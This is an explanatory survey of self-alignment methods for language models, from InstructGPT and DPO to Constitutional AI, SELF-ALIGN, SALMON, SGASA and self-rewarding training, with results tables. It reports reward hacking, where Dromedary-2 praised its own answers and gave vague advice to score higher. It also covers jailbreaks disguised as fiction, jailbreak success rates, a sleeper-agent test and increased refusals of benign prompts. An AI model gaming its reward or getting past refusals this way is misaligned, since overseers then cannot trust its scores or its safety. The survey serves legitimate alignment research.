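# Aligning language models with their own outputs: self-alignment without proprietary judges or human labels, and its dual-use effects

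## What self-alignment is and which outside help it removes

Self-alignment is a family of methods for training a language model towards desired behaviour with data or judgments that the model itself produces. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, which it learns to do from a very large collection of documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually rely on people to write good answers and choose between answers, or on a second, stronger model. In self-alignment, the model being trained does some or all of this work. How much it does varies greatly between methods, and a paper's title or abstract is often a poor guide to the amount.

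### From base model to assistant

A model that has completed only this first stage is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard way of turning a base model into an assistant. The team worked at OpenAI, started from the company's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT.

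The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that the models had produced for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a high score if the contractors would probably approve of the answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores.

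No one labels anything in that last step. Human judgement affects the assistant only through the reward model, so even the ordinary pipeline ends with one model scoring another's outputs.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is awkward to run because it uses several models at once and needs new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO and closely related methods appear throughout the self-alignment literature.

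The derivation starts from the usual goal: earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally the model as it stood before this stage. This problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the best model $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

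The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. The standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

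In words:

- $y_w$ is the better answer of a pair and $y_l$ the worse one. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to an answer. Dividing by the reference model's probability shows how far training has raised or lowered it, and $s(y)$ is the logarithm of that ratio.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly the reference holds the model. With a large $\beta$ a small shift already satisfies the loss.
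- $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1: the implied probability that $y_w$ is the better answer. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss large when that probability is low.

At the start the two models are identical, so the difference is zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer while halving that of the worse one, the implied probability rises to about 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most weight in training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. The drift penalty also remains, implicitly, in the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

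This formula depends on which answer in a pair is judged better, but it has no term for who made the judgment. That omission matters for self-alignment because the judgment can come from another model, or from the model being trained, even though Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind.

### The two outside sources, and why developers want to do without them

Self-alignment removes two sources of outside help, human labels and proprietary models. Human labels are demonstrations, ratings or choices between answers that people provide as training data. Proprietary models are closed commercial systems such as GPT-4. A developer can use one as a judge to score another model's answers, or as a teacher whose outputs the new model learns to reproduce. Training on another model's outputs in this way is called distillation.

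*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists several early open chatbots trained on the outputs of other models. Alpaca learned from 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and Vicuna from users' conversations with ChatGPT. Neither project needed a large labelling team of its own, but Sun and colleagues point out that both relied indirectly on human labels, which had been used to train the OpenAI models. A teacher model can also supply judgments. For one comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each example ten times and trained Llama models on the majority vote.

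Cost is the most common reason for removing this outside help. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis et al., 2024) puts the number of human annotations behind Llama 3 Instruct, the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3, in the millions. Computation is a smaller expense. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. A developer who downloads a base model doesn't pay for the model's original training, so labels can easily be the largest item in the budget.

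Labels also become outdated when developers change what they want from a model. Anthropic's older labels came from a period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive refusals. By the time of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the team considered evasiveness a fault, but the reward model had probably already learned to favour it from those labels. The team wanted to change its objective without collecting new ones. People also disagree about what a good answer is. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 73% agreement between their contractors, and to save money they had most comparisons labelled only once, each by one of about 40 contractors. Wen and colleagues worry that in the future some tasks will be too hard for people to judge reliably.

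Relying on a proprietary model also makes a developer dependent on its provider, which can raise the price, retire the model, refuse service or restrict how outputs are used. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google had comparable clauses. Providers revise these terms often, so what is allowed depends on the version in force at the time. These clauses apply most directly to distillation and to training with a closed model's verdicts. It is less clear that they cover using a closed judge only to evaluate a finished model.

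Self-alignment avoids the provider's terms, but the base model's licence can still apply. Sun and colleagues built their assistant, Dromedary, on LLaMA-65b, which Meta had made available for non-commercial research only.

### What each method still takes from outside

The table below compares ordinary human-feedback training and distillation with six methods that cut outside help. Constitutional AI has a model criticise, revise and compare answers using written principles, and SELF-ALIGN (Sun and colleagues) has a base model use such principles when answering. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) and ALMA also have the model score its own answers. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAO, in which the model writes the prompts too. ICM (Wen and colleagues) searches for the set of labels that a model rates most coherent.

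| Method | Starting model | Seed examples | Principles or criteria | Prompts | Judge during training | Evaluator afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-feedback training (InstructGPT) | GPT-3, a base model | Human demonstrations, about 13,000 prompts | OpenAI's instructions to contractors | From customers and contractors | Reward model trained on human rankings | Contractors; public benchmarks |
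| Distillation (Alpaca) | Base model | 52,000 examples from the teacher | None needed | Generated from 175 human-written tasks | None; the teacher's answers count as correct | Varies by project |
| Constitutional AI | Assistant already trained on human feedback, plus a base model | Hand-written sample critiques and revisions; 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | 42,496 human-written attempts to provoke harm; 135,296 human-written requests for help; more from a model | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Crowdworkers |
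| SELF-ALIGN | LLaMA-65b, a base model | 5 worked examples | 16 | Generated from 195 human-written seeds | None | Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA |
| Self-Rewarding | Base model | Human-written answers; sample verdicts with reasons and scores | 5 scoring criteria | Generated from the seed examples | The model itself | GPT-4-Turbo |
| ALMA | Llama 3 8B, a base model | 5,000 answered prompts; 4,000 human scores | A written scale from 0 to 10 | Generated from the seed prompts | The model itself, after training on the human scores | GPT-4o |
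| SAO | Gemma-2-9B-it or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both instruction-tuned | None | 4 judging criteria | Generated from ready-made descriptions of people | The model itself | GPT-4-Turbo; Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
| ICM | Llama 3.1 or Claude 4 Sonnet, before any assistant training | None | A task description and a consistency rule | Unlabelled examples from existing datasets | The model itself | Benchmark answer keys; a production reward model |

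SAO has the shortest list of inputs after the first column, but human labels come in through the instruction-tuned model listed in that column. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, usually with human labels. Yin and colleagues describe Self-Rewarding as "not fully self-synthetic" because it depends on human-labelled examples, but it starts from a base model, while SAO starts from models that Google and Meta had already made into assistants. If Yasunaga and colleagues are right about Llama 3 Instruct, the Llama version of SAO depends on millions of human annotations. SAO's own training stage uses no human labels, which is useful to anyone who wants to improve an already good assistant, but it is much weaker evidence that an assistant can be made without any human labels.

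Constitutional AI also relied on human feedback, though Bai and colleagues claim more narrowly that they used no human labels *for harmlessness*. The helpful assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions had already learned from human feedback, and human comparisons defined helpfulness throughout.

ALMA starts from an earlier stage and uses only 9,000 labelled examples, which is few by industry standards. According to its paper, it also distils nothing from external models. This is true of the data ALMA generates, but whether it is true of the 5,000 seed answers, from the open dataset Daring-Anteater, depends on whether people or external models wrote them.

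ICM goes furthest in removing labels, since it can start from a model with no assistant training and from random labels. People still choose the examples and describe the task. Wen and colleagues say that alignment in practice would still need humans to specify the principles and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

Self-Rewarding, ALMA and SAO all train without a proprietary judge, but a proprietary judge then scores the results (last column). The evidence that these methods work therefore still comes largely from closed models' preferences.

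### Three meanings of "aligned"

The definition of success also differs between these papers. In much of the work on self-judging, a model counts as aligned if a judge prefers its answers. Yin and colleagues rely chiefly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures a model's win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference answer. During training, their model ranks its own answers by relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. These criteria do not include harm, so a higher win rate does not show how the model responds to dangerous requests.

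Bai and colleagues' aligned assistant declines harmful requests and explains why. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The assistant they trained only for helpfulness was more helpful than the one they trained for both, but also more harmful.

A model may also count as aligned when it pursues whatever aims its trainer set. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, and do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They wanted a model that follows its user, and InstructGPT did so even when told to be as biased as possible, producing more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. It was aligned in this third sense but, on that request, not in the second. The same is true of Anthropic's helpful-only assistant, which behaved as its trainers intended.

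The third sense is what makes self-alignment dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, because it lowers the cost of making a model follow its trainer's aims, whatever they are. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models which follow intentions better are also easier to misuse, and that much depends on who holds the model. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor its customers and cut some of them off. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has no such control after release. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that keeping models behind a company's interface reduces transparency and gives more power to the provider, which decides what uses to allow.

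## Experiments that replace labels with written principles

A developer who stops collecting labels still has to specify what good behaviour is, usually in a short text that the model applies to its own answers. The text can be anything from one question to a few dozen rules. It is easy to write and change, and easier to inspect than a large set of labels because, as Bai and colleagues point out, no one can feasibly summarise tens of thousands of comparisons. But an instruction to be ethical only works on a model that has already learned roughly what people mean by "ethical". Each of these experiments therefore raises the question of how much of the result comes from the text and how much from the model's earlier training.

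### Critique, revision and AI-labelled comparisons

Constitutional AI begins with an assistant trained on human feedback for helpfulness only, which tends to comply with harmful requests. The first stage turns its bad answers into good training examples:

1. The assistant answers a prompt written to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app (an invented one).
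2. A fixed instruction asks the assistant to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes a critique: hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.
4. The researchers discard the critique and the first answer, and keep the original request with the revised answer.

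They repeated steps 2 and 3 four times per prompt, drawing one of the 16 revision principles at random each time. Crowdworkers had written just under a quarter of the prompts, and a model had generated the rest. They then trained a base model on all the revisions and on the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests, so that the new model would stay useful.

In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, normally a base model, receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers as options A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the pair of probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B, such as 0.6 and 0.4 for a close call. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The team also let the feedback model reason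 step by step before choosing. This made it far too confident, so they had to limit the probabilities to between 40 and 60% to keep the final assistant from giving extreme answers.

The feedback model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team combined these with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. People therefore labelled about 43% of the comparisons, even though the method is best known for removing human labels.

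Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the better answer at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The assistants trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, without losing much helpfulness, and were almost never evasive.

Part of this gap may come from the test itself. The team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the human-feedback assistant was trained on older labels that probably rewarded evasion. A fairer comparison would have used an assistant trained on human labels collected under the new instructions. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human ones for harmlessness, but it is weaker evidence that they are better.

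The exact wording of the principles had little effect on harmlessness. Using more principles did not significantly raise the harmlessness scores of the revisions, although the team expected it to make the answers more varied. Larger models revised their answers about equally well without writing a critique first. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still improved on the original answers. A large helpful model seems to need little more than a request to make its answers less harmful.

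The wording of the principles mattered more for tone. With too much training, the assistants became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and after reading samples they judged that this helped.

The first stage is easier to copy than the second because it needs no reinforcement learning. The team warned that this also helps people who want to train harmful systems.

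### Making an assistant from a base model

Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness could also be taught without human feedback, using only a base model and a lot of prompting, but they left this to others. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2023 with SELF-ALIGN, which has four stages.

In the first stage, the base model LLaMA-65b writes the prompts. It starts from 175 human-written tasks and generates 267,597 prompts in the same style. Another 20 seeds represent kinds of question that a language model can't answer or often gets wrong, such as those about future events or today's news. LLaMA generates topics and then questions for each kind, which adds 99,121 prompts.

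In the second stage, LLaMA answers them. Each question comes after a long prompt that contains five worked examples and 16 principles, which in condensed form are:

1. Ethical: discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity.
2. Informative: give accurate, relevant and current information.
3. Helpful: be positive, interesting and engaging.
4. Question assessment: check that a question is valid and ethical before answering.
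5. Reasoning: reason rigorously.
6. Multi-aspect: add relevant detail and cover several sides of a subject.
7. Candour: admit to not knowing.
8. Knowledge recitation: recite relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia.
9. Static: do not claim to have real-time information.
10. Clarification: ask when a question is ambiguous.
11. Numerical sensitivity: handle the user's numbers correctly.
12. Dated knowledge: remember that its information ends in 2021 and may be wrong.
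13. Step-by-step: justify an answer before giving it.
14. Balanced perspectives: present both sides of a controversy.
15. Creative: write poems, stories, code and so on when asked.
16. Operational: attempt tasks that a computer could carry out.

Only the first and fourth deal directly with harmful requests. Most of the others describe a competent assistant that knows its limits.

The worked examples show how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks who the president of the United States is in 2025. In a passage labelled "internal thoughts", the assistant reasons that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, so rules 3, 7 and 12 apply. It then says it cannot predict the president in 2025, names Joe Biden as the president in 2021 and recommends a current source. Given a new question, LLaMA follows the same pattern, listing the relevant rules before it answers. Constitutional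 AI instead uses a randomly chosen principle to correct an answer the model has already written. Removing low-quality answers left 258,878 pairs of questions and answers.

The third stage, principle engraving, trains LLaMA on these pairs with the principles, examples and internal thoughts removed. The model learns to answer the same way without the long prompt, which would otherwise take up about 1,800 tokens of every conversation. The fine-tuned model scored higher on alignment benchmarks than the original model did with the prompt.

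But its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage instead of addressing the question. So in the fourth stage, verbose cloning, the researchers gave it a prompt describing an assistant that specialises in long, detailed answers. They collected 358,777 of these answers and trained LLaMA on them, again without the prompt, to produce Dromedary.

The human input consisted of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. Sun and colleagues count this as fewer than 300 lines, compared with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure looks too high, because it matches the sum of that model's three sets of prompts, including 31,000 for reinforcement learning that no one labelled. Without those, the total is about 46,000, which is still far more than 300.

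The table below gives Dromedary's scores on two benchmarks. HHH Eval measures how often a model picks the more harmless, helpful or honest of two answers. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. Its two scores here are the share of written answers that were truthful and the share that were both truthful and informative.

| | LLaMA-65b | Alpaca-65b | Dromedary before stage 4 | Dromedary | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13b |
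| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHH: harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | – |
| HHH: helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |
| HHH: honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| HHH: overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | – |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.72 | – | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 | – | 0.84 |

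On HHH Eval, nearly all of Dromedary's improvement over its base model, LLaMA, is in harmlessness, while helpfulness and honesty rise by only two points each. On TruthfulQA, Dromedary beats LLaMA but falls well behind Vicuna, a much smaller model distilled from ChatGPT. When GPT-4 judged answers to a set of open-ended questions, it preferred Dromedary to Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but not to Vicuna or ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues also report a record 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, above GPT-4, but they used a modified way of ranking the choices, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The last stage made answers fuller but somewhat reduced multiple-choice accuracy, which the team calls a "verbose tax".

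Dromedary sometimes failed even on questions like those in its five worked examples. When the team asked about today's weather in New York, it recited the city's population and area. When they asked who Zhiqing Sun is (he is the paper's first author), it made up a professor born in 1966. One of the worked examples asks this same question and shows the assistant admitting that it doesn't know, and another deals with the weather. The model had these examples in its prompt when it generated its training data, but training on that data did not make the behaviour reliable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary sometimes breaks its principles, and that they cannot foresee every situation or conflict between rules. They left human evaluation and tests of individual principles to future work.

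### A reward model that reads its principles

SELF-ALIGN trains the principles into the model, so changing one requires generating new answers and training again. An ordinary reward model also has to be retrained to change what it rewards. During reinforcement learning, an assistant can exploit the reward model's weaknesses to earn higher scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Developers usually respond by collecting new human comparisons, as Meta did every week while training LLaMA-2-Chat. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the reward model the principles as part of its input, so a developer can change what it rewards by editing them.

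1. LLaMA-2-70b goes through an improved version of SELF-ALIGN, with 6 worked examples, and becomes a first assistant.
2. This assistant writes two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts. It then compares them under one principle $p$ at a time, which gives each principle a score:

$$s_p = \log P(\text{A} \mid p) - \log P(\text{B} \mid p)$$

Here $P(\text{A} \mid p)$ is the probability that the assistant picks A when principle $p$ is in the prompt. A positive score favours A. The researchers swap the order of the answers and average the two results, because models often favour an answer because of its position.

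3. The researchers write an opposite for every principle. The opposite of "Concise", for instance, calls for a response that avoids addressing the task directly. They attach a random selection of principles to each pair of answers, with some reversed. The principle with the largest score difference decides which answer counts as better. Suppose A wins by 0.5 on conciseness and B wins by 2 on honesty. B is then the better answer, unless the honesty principle is reversed, in which case A is.
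4. The reward model trains on these examples. Since the better answer can change when the principles change, it has to use the text to predict the label.
5. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each answer under three randomly drawn principles. The researchers included the ethical principle more often for prompts meant to provoke harm, and the one on consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems.

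The new assistant, Dromedary-2, learned to exploit even this reward model. It gave general advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers and added unnecessary lessons after solving maths problems. The researchers kept the same reward model but wrote an extra principle against each habit, which they report had a marked effect. They also report that different principles could make the assistant more helpful, honest or harmless, or less likely to refuse innocent requests. The reversed principles teach the reward model to follow prohibitions, but they also mean that its training included rewarding the opposite of good behaviour.

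On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4, compared with 6.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat and 7.9 for ChatGPT. It already scored 6.9 before reinforcement learning, so SELF-ALIGN alone matched LLaMA-2-Chat, and the new reward model added about half a point. Some of that gain may be due to length, since the training included a length bonus and model judges tend to favour long answers. On TruthfulQA, 84% of its answers were both truthful and informative, up from 75% before reinforcement learning. It scored higher than the base model on coding (40.6 against 31.5), but slightly lower on one set of hard reasoning problems answered directly (51.4 against 53.1). It still invented facts and made reasoning errors, which Sun and colleagues think may reflect the limits of a reward model built from the same kind of model.

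Dromedary-2 relied on existing human preference labels, although none were collected for it. Sun and colleagues first trained its reward model on 160,000 human preferences from a public Anthropic dataset, along with 160,000 from another public dataset. They list the model with 6 human demonstrations and no human preference annotations, against more than 1.4 million preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat, but the zero excludes those existing labels. The prompts also came largely from public collections, including 90,000 from users' conversations with ChatGPT.

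### Guidelines that the model writes itself

In all three methods so far, people write the principles. This becomes a problem when attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals by disguising a harmful request, for example as fiction or teaching material. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own guideline for each new kind of attack. They tested the method, SGASA, on small open-weight models already trained as assistants (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters).

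The model starts with a small set of prompts that people have labelled harmful or benign and generates more of both kinds. It classifies each new prompt several times and discards those it does not classify consistently. It then drafts a guideline for telling the two kinds apart and applies it to 200 of the generated prompts. Each request for a revised guideline includes up to eight harmful prompts that the model wrongly answered and eight benign ones that it wrongly refused. After four revisions, the model scores all five versions on another 200 prompts and keeps the best one.

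Wang and colleagues first tested the guideline by putting it in the prompt, without any training. Each score below is the average of two rates: how often the model avoids unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and how often it avoids refusing benign ones. GPT-4o judged any answer that was not an explicit refusal.

| Method | WildJailbreak 4B | 8B | 14B | MaliciousEducator 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
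| Untreated model | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.743 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.489 |
| SELF-ALIGN, supervised | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| SELF-ALIGN with DPO | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.717 | 0.522 | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Short safety prompt | 0.826 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.778 |
| Prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.928 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.878 |
| SGASA | 0.776 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.733 | 0.967 | 0.944 |

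The two larger models did better with their own guidelines than with either human-written prompt. The smallest, the 4B model, did worse on WildJailbreak with its own guideline than with either human-written prompt. The guideline was the main problem, since the model's score rose from 0.776 to 0.928 when it used the 8B model's guideline instead. The 4B model's guideline called for normal responses to clearly fictional prompts, but many jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as fiction. The 8B model's guideline required refusing certain requests even in a fictional context. The wording made a large difference here, unlike in Constitutional AI's tests, probably because a model can easily recognize openly harmful content but needs a precise rule when the harm is hidden.

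Wang and colleagues then trained the guideline into the 8B and 14B models, using supervised training on 200 examples of each kind, followed by DPO on 240 preference pairs. Without any guideline in the prompt, the supervised models scored 0.867 and 0.876 on WildJailbreak, lower than with the guideline but well above the untreated models. They also refused more benign prompts, with the 8B model's refusal rate rising from 3% before training to 17% afterwards. DPO slightly shifted the balance between safety and refusals but did not clearly improve both.

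SGASA makes jailbreaks harder, but an attacker who adapts to the model can still get through. The researchers ran two automated searches for working jailbreaks, with only about 12 attempts per harmful request. The searches succeeded on 28 to 58% of requests against the best SGASA-trained model in each test, compared with 54 to 84% against the untreated models.

### A single question to a frozen copy

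Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as cheating at coding problems, can make it behave unethically in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, aims to protect a model from this during training with a single question, the shortest text used in this line of work.

Kolář adds what he calls a conscience step to such training. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training begins, reviews each output against a question such as "Is my motive, reasoning, and result ethical?". When it flags an output, the method generates an ethical alternative and stores the two as a preference pair. Each training step then combines two losses:

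$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The first term teaches the coding task by imitation, and the second is the DPO loss on the stored pairs. Kolář set $\lambda$ to 0.1 so that the ethical correction would not interfere with the task. Training took about 3% longer, and the model learned to cheat at code just as well. Imitating good answers without the flagged bad ones did not work.

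Kolář tested the conscience step on Qwen3-4B, with a larger Qwen3 model scoring the answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with the step and 85 without it. A method that adjusts the model's internal representations scored 90, and its difference from 91 is within the margin of error. When Kolář read the answers, he found that the judge had given 85 or 90 to some that it merely disagreed with. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because an average of 85 may include very little misconduct.

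The choice of question hardly mattered. Most of the experiments used a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but Kolář got similar results by asking what Jesus or a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. Like the results on the number of principles in Constitutional AI, this suggests that the question mostly activates a concept of ethical behaviour the model already has. Qwen3-4B had already been trained as an assistant, so at least part of that concept probably came from its developers.

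The method misses any problem that the frozen copy fails to recognise. Kolář tested it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger makes it misbehave. The conscience step detected nothing wrong before the trigger and corrected the behaviour only afterwards. His experiment used one small model and one main training scenario, which is far too little to support his broader claim that an ethical starting model guarantees an ethical successor.

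### The older methods on small open models

Bai and colleagues used models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at recognising harm. Sun and colleagues used models of 65 and 70 billion parameters. The two newer papers include the older methods as comparisons, which gives some evidence about whether principles work as well on the much smaller models that individuals can afford to train.

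SELF-ALIGN performed poorly in tests by Wang and colleagues. Its two versions changed the Qwen3 scores by between −0.045 and +0.055, while a short safety prompt without training raised them by at least 0.119. Training on self-generated answers can only pass on what those answers contain. If a model complies with a disguised harmful request despite having 16 general principles in its prompt, it learns to comply again. SGASA partly avoids this by keeping only answers that refuse harmful prompts and help with benign ones.

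In Kolář's comparison run on Qwen3-4B, Constitutional AI scored 87, with a spread of 2 points, against 85 for no treatment. This is at most a small gain, but Bai and colleagues designed the method to build a harmless assistant, not to protect one from later training on a bad task, as Kolář used it.

Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, and both start from models that were already assistants. They give good reason to doubt that general principles add much protection to a small modern assistant, but they do not test SELF-ALIGN's original claim, which was about turning a base model into an assistant.

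## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

A model that can apply a written principle to an answer can also score the answer or rank it against another. In self-judging methods, the model writes several answers to a prompt, judges which is best using only a few general criteria such as relevance and clarity, and trains on that judgment. The results depend heavily on how well the model judges. They are also hard to measure, because the usual benchmarks use other language models as judges, and these have their own biases.

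### The self-rewarding loop

Most of this work builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University. In ordinary training, the reward model learns from labels by people, who can only recognise answers up to a certain quality, and it stays fixed while the assistant improves. Yuan and colleagues hoped that if one model both answered and judged, its judging would improve along with its answers. They used Llama 2 70B, a base model, and Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

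1. The team trained the base model on 3,200 highly ranked human answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example gives reasons followed by a score out of five. Open Assistant has rankings but no reasons or scores, so a model trained only on the human answers wrote them, and the team kept those whose order matched the human ranking.
2. The trained model writes four answers to each new prompt.
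3. It scores each answer three times, and the team averages the scores. An answer can earn one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The new model repeats steps 2 to 4 with new prompts.

The first of the paper's three iterations trained the model on human data. The model learned from its own judgments only in the other two, from 3,964 pairs and then from 6,942.

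| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

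The final model had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.2%) and one 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%), but its answers had more than doubled in length, which the team acknowledges may have contributed. The team members also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and like GPT-4 they preferred the later iterations. This supports GPT-4's judgments, although people can favour long answers too. The model got slightly worse on science and factual questions.

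Most of the improvement in the model's judging came from human rankings. A model trained only on human answers agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the 1,630 judging examples built from those rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added another three percentage points. The judging prompt also had a large effect. The model trained only on human answers agreed with people on just 26.6% of pairs when the prompt used a different five-point scale, presented as multiple choice.

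Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, although a separate experiment found that the model being trained could write them instead. Every 200 training steps, the proprietary model Claude 2 compared the latest version of the model with the previous one, and the team used these comparisons to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 therefore helped to determine the final model, though it supplied no training data. The team did not evaluate safety and listed it as future work.

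### Getting finer scores

A scale with few steps produces many ties, and a tied pair teaches the model nothing. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code is correct. They ignored the word the model would write and used the probabilities it assigned to the two words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

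In one example, a correct Fibonacci function scored 0.67 and a faulty one scored 0.35. The team tested both kinds of score on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Across eight small instruction-tuned models, the yes-or-no score picked the better answer in 60 to 78% of cases, and the five-point score in 17 to 50%. Random guessing would reach 50%, so the low figures mostly reflect ties, which count as errors. The five-point score did so badly on base models that the team left those models out of the comparison.

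The yes-or-no score needs a question suited to the type of request. When Garg and colleagues deliberately mismatched questions and requests, the average accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 78% to 58%, and its accuracy on safety dropped from 93% to 58%.

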